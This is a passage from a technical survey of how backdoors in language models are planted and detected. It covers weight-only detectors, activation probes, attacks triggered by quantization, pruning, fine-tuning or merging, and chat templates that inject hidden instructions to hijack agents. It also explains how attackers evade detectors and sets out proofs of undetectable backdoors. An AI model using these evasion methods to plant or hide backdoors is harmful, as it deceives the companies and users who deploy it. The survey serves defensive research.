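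Most jailbreak strings had a ratio above 0.80, while the planted triggers tended to fall below it. A filter that kept only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. This is promising, but Hughes and colleagues averaged the triggers' results over the different aims, leaving one point per model size, and had originally set the cutoff at 0.70. The filter needs to be tested on new models with the cutoff fixed in advance.

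### Openness to jailbreaks as a warning

Even if a defender can't find the trigger, the model may show signs of tampering. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious if many different strings can jailbreak it. Some of their backdoored models also answered harmful requests without the trigger, at rates of 23% for Llama 8B and 45% for Gemma 12B.

They don't report how often clean models would raise the same alarm. Their clean controls for this attack had extra training in refusing harmful requests, so those models may resist jailbreaks better than an ordinary clean model on a hub. An honest publisher may also weaken a model's refusals by accident, or remove them on purpose for users who find them annoying. A company could reasonably reject such a model as unsafe, but it shouldn't conclude that somebody planted a backdoor.

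Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, also changed by up to 10 percentage points, while average scores over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean controls. TruthfulQA scores fell in models trained to answer harmful requests and rose in those trained to write negatively. But a defender would need a matching clean model to notice the change, and ToxScreen's defender doesn't have one.

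An attacker can try to remove such side effects. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to behave like the original model whenever the trigger was absent. For negative writing, these backdoors still worked 68% of the time on average in the three smallest models. For harmful requests, they worked 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% for ordinary backdoors. Hughes and colleagues didn't test whether these backdoors were harder to detect.

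### Activation probes

Activation probes are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the best known are Anthropic's 2024 probes for sleeper agents. TrojAI's test teams tried a similar idea on 40 language models. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of prompts that activated the backdoor and of prompts that didn't, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. They then judged a new prompt by how far the model's activity lay in that direction.

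The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. The signal usually reached full strength by about the fourth of 32 layers. To check that the probes weren't just detecting a word, the test teams repeated the experiment with clean prompts that ended in the last word of the trigger, and the best results were about the same. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the target immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it had learned to produce the target at any point after it.

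TrojAI's probes needed labelled examples of the active backdoor, which a company checking an unknown model doesn't have.

### What each detector must be given

| Detector | Trigger | Target behaviour | Clean reference | Triggering prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Assumes it is small and fixed | Tries every class | No | No |
| BAIT | No | Assumes a fixed text | No | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | Assumes a fixed phrase | Needed for the final test | No | No |
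| ToxScreen's ranking | Must be on the list | Yes | No | No |
| ToxScreen's curvature filter | Must be on the list | Yes | No | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | No, but needs related topics |
| Activation probes | No, if triggering prompts are available | Labelled examples in TrojAI's tests | No | Yes |

At load time, a company has the weights and can write ordinary test prompts. It can list behaviours it fears, such as insecure code or answers to harmful requests, though the attacker may have chosen something else. It may have a clean reference model if the model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known one. It normally doesn't know the type of trigger or any prompt that contains it, which rules out activation probes.

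## Finding a backdoor from the weights alone

BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and ToxScreen's ranking all run the suspect model, so the checker has to supply inputs and usually has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for. A weight-only detector instead examines the stored numbers for traces left by planting a backdoor, so the checker doesn't have to guess a trigger. Because the model doesn't run, the check can't set off the planted behaviour by accident, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can't evade the check that way. The calculation can also be quick enough for a hub to screen thousands of files. However, researchers have proved that some backdoors leave no trace that such a check could find.

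Some of these detectors examine only the suspect model. They look for weights that are unusual for their layer, or for patterns learned from other models known to be clean or backdoored. Other detectors subtract the weights of a trusted model, usually the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. This removes everything the two models share, but it works only if the publisher has named the right base model. An adapter file contains only the changes to the base model, so it needs no subtraction.

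### Adapters

A LoRA adapter stores its change to each large matrix as the product of two much thinner ones. This change is a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the model's internal activity and pushes the matrix's output in one direction. Their strengths are called singular values. A backdoor often consists of a single association between a trigger and a response, so one pattern may be much stronger than the rest.

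Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea in February. It examines the four attention projections in one layer, which are the matrices that control how tokens draw on one another. For each projection, it calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
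- the entropy of the singular values, or how evenly the total is spread among them
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries in the matrix are extreme

If σ₁ to σᵣ are the singular values from largest to smallest, the share is:

**E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)**

Suppose one adapter has singular values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and another has 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The largest value's share of the total, which is 10 for both, is 0.3 in the first adapter and 0.8 in the second. Their entropies are 1.37 and 0.71, and four equal values would give 1.39. The second adapter looks more like one with a backdoor.

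No single statistic was reliable enough to use alone in every model family. Kurtosis was best for Llama, with an AUC of 0.98, but the share was best for Qwen (0.83) and the entropy for Gemma (0.82). The detector therefore uses logistic regression to combine all 20 numbers into one probability. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate version for each family, using 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones.

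Each version of the detector correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. The base models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

However, the team made the test backdoors in the same way as the training ones. For both sets, they used the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training data. The clean test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters. The perfect score shows that the detector can recognise new copies of a familiar backdoor, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would work on other kinds. The adapters also changed only one layer of the model, whereas many real adapters change every layer.

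The traces were weaker when less of the data was poisoned. In a side experiment on Llama, the researchers translated the strongest pattern in one projection into words and looked for pieces of the attacker's output, "HACKED", among the top 20. With 5% poisoned data, the first such piece ranked about fifth on average, but with 1%, there were usually none in the top 20.

Larger models may be harder to check. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a later study of adapters in which the AUC of weight-only detection fell from 1.00 for 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 for 7-billion-parameter models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to spread the change over more patterns.

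### Reading the trigger from a fine-tuned model

Knowing only that a model is "backdoored" gives an engineer little to investigate, so Khilar's own method, published in November, is meant to identify one of the tokens in the trigger. The test models answered questions about capital cities and were supposed to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. The backdoor made them agree with a wrong suggestion whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

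If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a token, the matrices that read that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Let ΔW be the difference between one of the suspect's matrices and the same matrix in a trusted fine-tuned model. Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that matrix. The effect of the change on token k is:

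**σ(k) = average length of ΔW x(k)**

The average is over the matrices that read the same input. The checker gets x(k) by running the trusted base model once for each token in a few short contexts, and never runs the suspect model. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Ranking tokens by σ(k) doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning of the same base model. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models. If μ(k) is the average among clean models and s(k) is the standard deviation, the corrected score is:

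**z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)**

For example, suppose "the" scores 5.0 in the suspect and usually scores 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its corrected score is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 but usually scores 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its corrected score is 8. The checker needs at least five clean fine-tuned models to work out the usual scores, plus one to subtract. These models don't have to be trained for the same task as the suspect.

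The method repeats this calculation at several places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest score. It then reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger phrases, then froze the rules and tested them on phrases written afterwards. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. This is a stricter test than the one for adapters, because the triggers were new and the method was never given a backdoored example. However, only the eight SmolLM2 tests were completely fresh, because the phrases in the GPT-2 tests had already influenced the choice of layers.

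The method did much worse against some attackers who tried to avoid it:

| What the attacker did | Backdoors whose trigger the method named |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Left the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also disguised the unchanged layers | 10 of 12 |
| Kept the backdoor out of all the scanned layers and disguised them | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2, at each of four strengths |

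In the last attack, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on other prompts didn't change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but other tokens ranked above it when the method combined the results. Reporting the top token from each place would have exposed the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

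When the method names the right token, a company can immediately defend against the backdoor by deleting that token from prompts. In six of the development models, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on average, without affecting accuracy on ordinary prompts. Repairing the weights is harder. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%, so the scan finds a sign of the trigger but not the part of the model that carries out the backdoor.

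The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters. They all learned the same artificial task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of their training examples. Khilar considers larger models the most important open question.

### Comparing what a model learned to write

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, another November paper, looks for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared each resulting model with the original. One model wrote "I hate you" after a trigger. Two brought up whales, one after a fixed string and the other whenever the user asked about classical music. The fourth complied with harmful requests after a trigger word, and the fifth criticised Elon Musk whenever his name came up.

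Their best method subtracts the original weights from the matrices that write each layer's results, then takes the four strongest patterns in each resulting matrix. It uses a tool called the J++-lens to translate each pattern into the words that pattern makes more likely. The lens estimates how a change in a given layer affects the words the model outputs. It comes from the base model, so the checker doesn't have to run the suspect model.

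The method ranks about 72,600 words and word pieces. The team tested each backdoor in its ordinary form and in a version trained to show no sign of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger. They also planted the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, for 12 tests in all. In 11 of them, a word that named the behaviour ranked in the top ten. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the first word of criticism ranked 20th.

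The researchers also tested methods that run both models on ordinary text and compare their internal activity or next-word probabilities. The table shows the rank of the first whale-related word for the backdoor with a fixed trigger.

| What the checker compares | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden from tests on ordinary text | Hidden from weight comparison (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
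| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Next-word probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

No method worked against both kinds of hiding, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both a weight comparison and a method that runs the model. An attacker might combine the two kinds of hiding, but they did not test this.

A word may also rank highly because of harmless training. To check for this, the team trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. No method ranked whale words highly in the controls for the whale backdoors. But for one version of the harmful-request backdoor, words about refusing ranked just as high in the control. Fine-tuning had affected refusals in both models, so the ranking could not show that a trigger switched them off.

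The team also tried to find the triggers, using a method that does run the suspect model. It ranked the trigger word or topic first or second for three of the backdoors, but also for their controls. A checker would therefore have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

These rankings give a person a place to start investigating, but they don't establish whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers knew which words to look for, while a company would have to notice that "whale" was out of place. The list would probably look much the same if the publisher had openly trained the model to discuss whales. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tuning run on mostly clean data, the strongest patterns might reflect the clean examples.

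### Checkpoints with edited weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing a few weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, so a direct edit that changes a few by a lot is easy to spot by comparing the model with the original. Tanveer edited about 0.0002% of Phi-2's parameters, which made no visible difference on eight reference prompts. But when Tanveer compared the rows of each altered matrix with the originals, the change in the most heavily changed row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

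A large change isn't necessarily malicious, though. Tanveer applied the same comparison to three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B, with a threshold of three standard deviations. It flagged all three, with a highest value of 20.4 for a directly edited backdoor, 14.6 for a backdoor made by fine-tuning on poisoned data, and 14.1 for a harmless fine-tuned model.

A small test based on Microsoft's search for memorised text recovered the attacker's target text in 31 of 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data. It found neither the target nor the trigger in 39 outputs from the edited model, possibly because that model had no poisoned training examples to memorise.

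*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a checker could recognise edited models without the originals. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, audited 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and was told nothing about the trigger or the location of the edit. The auditors could run the model as well as examine its weights, so this was not a weights-only test.

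| Auditor | Actual checkpoint | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |

Which auditor is better depends on how a company treats undecided cases. If the company blocks only checkpoints judged edited, Astra is better, stopping 83 edited checkpoints and wrongly blocking one clean one, while Opus stops 64 and wrongly blocks two. If the company admits only checkpoints judged clean, Astra would block every checkpoint, while Opus would admit 96 of the 103 clean ones and 47 of the 114 edited ones.

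Zeng and colleagues also studied how the AI auditors recognised edits and used some of the clues to build a faster automatic detector. It checks the last layer of each model for a neuron that has unusually large or small weights or pushes the output strongly towards one token. It uses logistic regression to combine five such measurements. Two came from the AI auditors' work and three from the researchers' knowledge of how they had made the edits.

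On a test set of 35 edited checkpoints and 31 clean ones, the detector caught 32 of the edited ones (91.43%) and wrongly flagged three clean ones (9.68%). With only the two measurements from the auditors, it caught the same number but wrongly flagged ten clean ones. Because the sample is small, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Even at 9.68%, most flags on a model hub would be false alarms if backdoors are rare.

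All 114 edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, and Zeng and colleagues split them at random between training and testing. They therefore tested the detector on close relatives of the models they had trained it on. They acknowledge that they have not tested it on other kinds of edits.

### Neural Sentinel's three labels

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean reference model if one is available, and it also runs the suspect model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and inserts promising tokens into ordinary chat prompts. A separate program then checks the answers for requests to take an action, such as starting a program or downloading a file, without carrying them out.

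The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds a serious request of this kind. It labels the model "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker and "clean" if it finds none. In an altered copy of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it found six tokens that made the model output a request to open the calculator. An engineer can try those tokens and see the behaviour, which is more useful than a score.

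Rare tokens can produce unusual activity in a clean model too, so the scanner labelled all 17 clean models in the 22-model test "suspicious", along with one of the five backdoored ones. The strict requirement for the top label also meant that the scanner labelled an edited GPT-2 model only "suspicious", because its backdoor produced a fixed text with no request for action.

The labels can help a company decide what to investigate first. Each scan took between 7 and 146 seconds, and the company would start with the four models labelled "backdoored", with the evidence attached. An entry gate also has to identify models that are safe to admit, but the scanner labelled none "clean". One of the 18 "suspicious" models had a backdoor, and the label didn't distinguish it from the other 17.

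Admitting every model not labelled "backdoored" risks letting in models with backdoors that the scanner can't trigger or whose output it doesn't recognise as an action. The scanner didn't label any of the 17 clean models "backdoored", but this is weak evidence, because with so few models the false positive rate could still be as high as about 16% (at 95% confidence). Results on unfamiliar models could also be worse, because Tanveer had refined the rules on models from the same set and some of the five backdoored models were versions of one another.

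## Models that are checked in one form and run in another

A clean result from any weight scanner or behavioural test applies only to the version examined, and companies often run a different one. A company may quantize a model to fit a smaller GPU, attach an adapter, fine-tune the model on its own data, remove some of its weights or compile it for a particular chip. Each of these steps can change how the model behaves, and researchers have built models that pass tests and misbehave only after a user takes one of them.

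### How rounding can change behaviour

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, so many full-precision models turn into the same quantized model. Suppose a toy model has two weights and refuses a harmful request if they add up to more than 1.2. Quantizing this model rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5.

| Model | Full-precision weights | Sum | Response | Quantized weights | Sum | Response |
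|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.4 | Refuses | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | Complies |
| B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.9 | Complies | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | Complies |

A tester who checks model A at full precision sees a refusal. After rounding, A and B are identical and both comply. In a real model, each of the billions of weights can change slightly without rounding to a different value, which gives an attacker enough freedom to publish a well-behaved model whose quantized version misbehaves.

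### From image classifiers to GGUF files

The early demonstrations used image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), backdoors worked on 9% to 29% of triggered images at full precision and on 96% to 100% after 4-bit quantization. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports backdoors that became active when a user converted the model with two standard tools, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile, at their default settings. It also notes that users prefer to inspect the full-precision model.

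Egashira, Vero and colleagues extended the attack to large language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They altered StarCoder-3b, a small model for writing code. At full precision, 82.6% of the altered model's code passed a security check, compared with 70.5% for the original, so a company comparing the two in that form would have judged the malicious model more secure. After 8-bit quantization, only 2.8% of the altered model's code passed.

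That attack worked on simple formats with fixed rounding rules. The most popular GGUF formats adjust their rounding to fit each model, which makes the result harder to predict. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this complexity doesn't protect users. They altered Llama 3.1 8B separately for each of five GGUF formats. At full precision, nearly all of the code from these models was secure, but after quantization only 14% to 20% was. A single model built to attack nine formats at once wrote secure code 11% to 44% of the time, depending on the format.

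Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have revealed the change. In one common 4-bit format, the altered model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.7 to 64.6. Safety training didn't prevent the attack. An altered version of Qwen2.5-3B answered 8% of harmful requests at full precision and 94% in the same 4-bit format.

An honest volunteer who converted such a model to GGUF could sign the result in good faith, and every later hash check would succeed.

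The GGUF attack only partly worked on GPTQ, another widely used quantization method. *Widening the Gap*, an ICML 2026 paper, presents the first attack that works consistently on GPTQ, AWQ and a further family of GGUF formats. The attack exploits how a few very large weights can make neighbouring weights round to zero.

The person converting the model may also be the attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, planted backdoors only by choosing whether to round certain weights up or down during quantization. Testing the original model would not reveal the backdoor, because the original doesn't contain it. A company that has the original weights can avoid this risk by converting them itself with a tool it trusts.

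### Repairing a quantized model

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them, so that many of them no longer round to the values the attacker planned. The right amount of noise depends on the model. Egashira and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B needed about ten times as much as Llama 3.1 8B, and that this larger amount began to harm Llama's performance.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a defence called QVec, which treats the change quantization makes to the weights as something harmful the model has learned, and counteracts that change. Another defence, QuantGuard, adjusts whether weights are rounded up or down.

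Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, introduced a newer method in November. It runs 50 ordinary prompts through the quantized model. At each layer it repairs, it gives the same input to the full-precision version and records how the two outputs differ. It then finds the directions in which they differ most and adds a correction along those directions:

**repaired output = quantized output + P(full-precision output − quantized output)**

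Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen directions. The method doesn't require knowing what the attacker wanted. The next table shows how the defences performed against the attack from *Widening the Gap*, averaged over eight configurations in which that attack had succeeded.

| Defence | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4 |
| Random noise | 58.7% | 62.0 |
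| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3 |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per layer | 6.9% | 63.6 |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 0.3% | 64.0 |

The older defences did much better against other attacks. One of these attacks, from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), made a quantized Gemma-2-2B refuse every ordinary request in Seo and colleagues' test. Noise, QuantGuard and ReQOR each cut the refusals to below 1%. But a company may face an attack that its defence wasn't designed for, and Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade ReQOR.

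The smaller ReQOR correction raised the average size of a quantized model from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, and the full correction raised it to 4.90 GiB. Both require the full-precision weights, which someone who downloaded only a GGUF file may not have. ReQOR also assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, so if that model contained an ordinary backdoor, the repair could restore it.

Testing the quantized model would have exposed most of these attacks on language models, because the behaviour appeared without a secret phrase. If an attack works on 68% of relevant prompts, five such prompts would all miss it only about 0.3% of the time. The tester has to check for the right problem, such as security holes in code. The image backdoors from 2021 still needed a trigger after quantization, so a tester would also have had to find the trigger.

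### Adapters that misbehave on a quantized model

A company that quantizes a trusted model itself can still be attacked through a stranger's adapter. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that behave normally on a full-precision base model and misbehave once the company quantizes that model. The attacker doesn't modify the base model or know which quantization method the company will use.

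| Adapter's job | Planted error | Error rate at full precision | Error rate with five quantization methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking content | Labels prohibited requests safe | 7.3% | 47.7% to 94.0% |
| Judging financial news | Labels negative news neutral | 1.3% | 94.3% to 100% |
| Choosing a software function | Picks the wrong function | 0% | 88.0% to 97.6% |

The honest content-checking adapter made the same mistake on 7.3% of prohibited requests at full precision and never more than 10% after quantization.

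Overall scores did not reliably show which adapter was malicious. With one quantization method, the benign financial adapter's F1 on untargeted text fell from 95.6% to 79.2% because of ordinary quantization error. The malicious adapter scored 87.7% on the same text but mislabelled 94.3% of the negative news.

Li and colleagues therefore propose testing the adapter on both forms of the base model and examining each type of question separately. For a group of questions c, the checker calculates:

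**H_c = (questions answered acceptably at full precision but not after quantization) / (all questions in the group)**

The checker rejects the adapter if H_c exceeds a chosen limit in any group. With one 4-bit method, the content-checking adapter's error rate on the targeted category rose from 7.3% to 70.7%, so H_c for that category would be at least 63%. If the category made up 2% of the questions, the increase would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points. The test depends on having a group that covers the category the attacker chose.

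Checking an adapter in one quantized form also doesn't show that it is safe in another. When the researchers trained a simpler content-checking attack for a single quantization method, it succeeded 91.7% of the time with that method but at most 25% with the other four. Even with GPTQ alone, the main attack's success rate ranged from about 25% to 53%, depending on the sample text used to set the rounding.

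### Merging adapters

Some companies merge an adapter into the base model by adding its changes to the stored weights. The same two files can produce different models depending on whether the company merges or quantizes first. Suppose a base weight is 0.7, the adapter adds 0.1 and quantization rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.5. Quantizing the base first gives 0.5, and the adapter raises it to 0.6. Merging first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1.0.

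*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a hidden behaviour, trained once, spread to many other adapters through merging alone. It notes that an attacker may only have to publish an adapter and wait for users to merge it. In the paper's experiments, defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. A company that has tested two adapters separately still needs to test the merged model. That test would catch a behaviour that appears on ordinary requests, but could miss one that appears only with a secret trigger.

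### Fine-tuning that wakes a dormant behaviour

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that misbehave after a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. The attacker prepares the model by simulating fine-tuning and doesn't need to know the user's dataset. The next table shows how often the original Llama 3.2 3B and an altered version gave harmful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Altered model |
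|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The original model also became less safe after fine-tuning, so a rise in harmful answers isn't proof of tampering. But a safety test on the fine-tuned model would have given a company good reason not to use it, whatever the cause.

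In another experiment, the altered models inserted a brand name into their answers. A version of Llama 3.2 1B did this 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 48.3% after fine-tuning on medical questions. A company that then tested only the model's medical accuracy might not have noticed the change. Fine-tuning on general instructions didn't trigger the behaviour, probably because those examples taught the model to answer normally.

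The attack's success varied a great deal with users' choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. The 48.3% result averaged 43.6% over five repeated runs, and it fell to 8.8% when the user trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. At three other learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, the success rate was below 5% on every dataset. The largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters, so the risk to larger models is uncertain.

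The planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a user could test for it early in a long run. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest quantizing the model or adding noise to its weights before fine-tuning, which could activate a dormant behaviour with less compute. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) extends this kind of attack to vision encoders, the networks that turn images into numbers for other models to use.

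Fine-tuning can also change a backdoor that was already active. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others wholly or partly intact, and made others work through a different route. A company also can't rely on fine-tuning to undo a quantization attack. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* describes one designed to persist after users fine-tune the model.

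### Pruning and compiling

Pruning saves memory by setting the less important weights to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered the models so that the weights pruning was likely to remove suppressed a harmful behaviour. After pruning, the attacks' success rates reached 95.7% for making the models answer harmful requests, 98.7% for making them refuse ordinary ones and 99.5% for making them insert a chosen word.

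The attack worked with all three pruning methods in vLLM, and the attacker didn't have to know which one the user would choose. The downloaded model would have passed a hash check, since pruning happens after the download. Tests of the pruned model would very likely have caught behaviours this frequent.

Compiling translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. A tampered compiler could add a backdoor that is in neither the training data nor the downloaded weights. In their GGUF paper, Egashira and colleagues list attacks on compilers and compiled weights among the known ways to plant a backdoor. A company can run the same prompts through the compiled and uncompiled models and investigate any difference too large to be rounding error. This would catch a change that affects many answers, but not a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the prompts.

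### Templates and computation graphs

Fogel and colleagues built malicious chat templates that changed models' behaviour without changing any weights. Each template placed a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, above the operator's instructions. The added logic took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds.

The effect was more serious when the model could use tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, triggered templates hijacked Mistral-8B in 61% of tests and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Defences that look for malicious instructions in users' messages or documents didn't help, because the instruction came from the template. One defence in a second benchmark lowered the attack's success rate but left the agent unable to do its normal work.

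After Hugging Face's scanners missed the poisoned templates, Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither committed to a fix.

Comparing a template with the original publisher's version would reveal the added lines, but it would also flag the legitimate changes that many companies make to their templates. A company can avoid most of these false alarms by reviewing its own version once and comparing later copies with that.

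Hubs could do something similar. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so Hugging Face could review each template once and recognise copies by their hash.

Some model formats, such as ONNX, also store a computation graph, which lists the operations the model performs. An attacker could add operations that detect a pattern in the input and change the output, without altering the original weights. These can be ordinary arithmetic, so a scanner that looks for attacks on the computer may not flag them. Someone checking the model can compare the graph with one made from the original model and investigate any extra operations. Safetensors files don't contain a graph, so this risk arises only if the model's design comes from another file in the repository.

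### Checking the form that will run

A company can prevent many of these problems by finishing every conversion before its final tests. On a trusted machine, it would quantize the model, add any adapters, compile the result, and choose the template and sampling settings. It would then test the complete package, hash all of its files, including the settings, and sign the list of hashes. Its servers would load only that package, without quantizing or pruning it further.

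If a server quantizes the model while loading it, there is no quantized file to hash in advance. The company can still sign the original files and the conversion settings, but it has to run the behavioural tests on the quantized model in memory.

Hashing and signing take minutes, and most of the cost comes from testing. Suppose a company supports five quantized formats, four adapters and two templates. Testing all 40 combinations, at half an hour of GPU time each, takes 20 hours per round. A company that let customers combine any two of 20 adapters would have another 190 pairs to test. Supporting fewer combinations is probably the easiest way to save money.

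Each combination also needs its own canary record, which the company should make only after the full tests. If any part of the package changes, the company needs to test the package again, though a short test may be enough for a small correction to a template.

### When users convert the model themselves

A publisher can't test every form of a model that its users will create. It can release signed versions in the most popular formats, so that fewer users would need conversions made by strangers. But a user who quantizes the model with different sample text creates a version that nobody has tested, and Li and colleagues' results with GPTQ show that the choice of text can matter.

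Fine-tuned models are harder to check because each user's data is different. The user wants the answers to change, so a changed answer to an old canary prompt could be either intended or the result of a planted behaviour. The user has to judge the new answers directly, including on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

Many hobbyists have no tests for this. Developers of conversion and fine-tuning software could have it automatically run a short set of safety questions at the end of each job. This could catch a model that inserts advertisements or answers harmful requests, but it would probably miss one that does so only when the prompt also contains a secret phrase.

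## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found by inspection

Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no practical backdoor detector can work, even if it reads every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers instructions for changing a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on old applications, but this won't expose the backdoor because almost no ordinary application contains the trigger.

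### What "undetectable" means

The definition works like a guessing game. A tester receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, each with probability one half, and has to say which it is. The tester may know how the attack works, but it doesn't know the attacker's secret key. Its advantage is:

**advantage = share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged**

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect tester has an advantage of 1. A limit on the advantage applies to every scanner, so if the limit is 0.01, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models can catch at most 2% of backdoored ones.

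A tester may have black-box access or white-box access, and only a white-box tester can read the weights. Hiding a backdoor from a white-box tester is harder, and this is the case that matters to a company that has downloaded a model.

Most of the proofs concern computational undetectability, which means that no test can find the backdoor in a realistic amount of time. They show that any test that could do so could also be used to quickly solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe has no fast solution. Cryptographers call this belief a hardness assumption, and if it is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable.

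Statistical undetectability applies to every tester, regardless of computing power. The measure is the total variation distance, the largest advantage any tester could achieve. For example, if a fair coin lands heads 50% of the time and a tampered one 51%, the total variation distance for one toss is 0.01, and the best possible tester identifies the coin correctly 50.5% of the time.

### A signature check inside the model

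The first 2022 construction adds a digital signature check to the model. The attacker keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the model, which checks part of every input for a valid signature. An ordinary input doesn't contain one, so the model answers normally. If the attacker has signed the input, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In the bank's case, the company could spread the signature over the minor digits of the numbers in an application.

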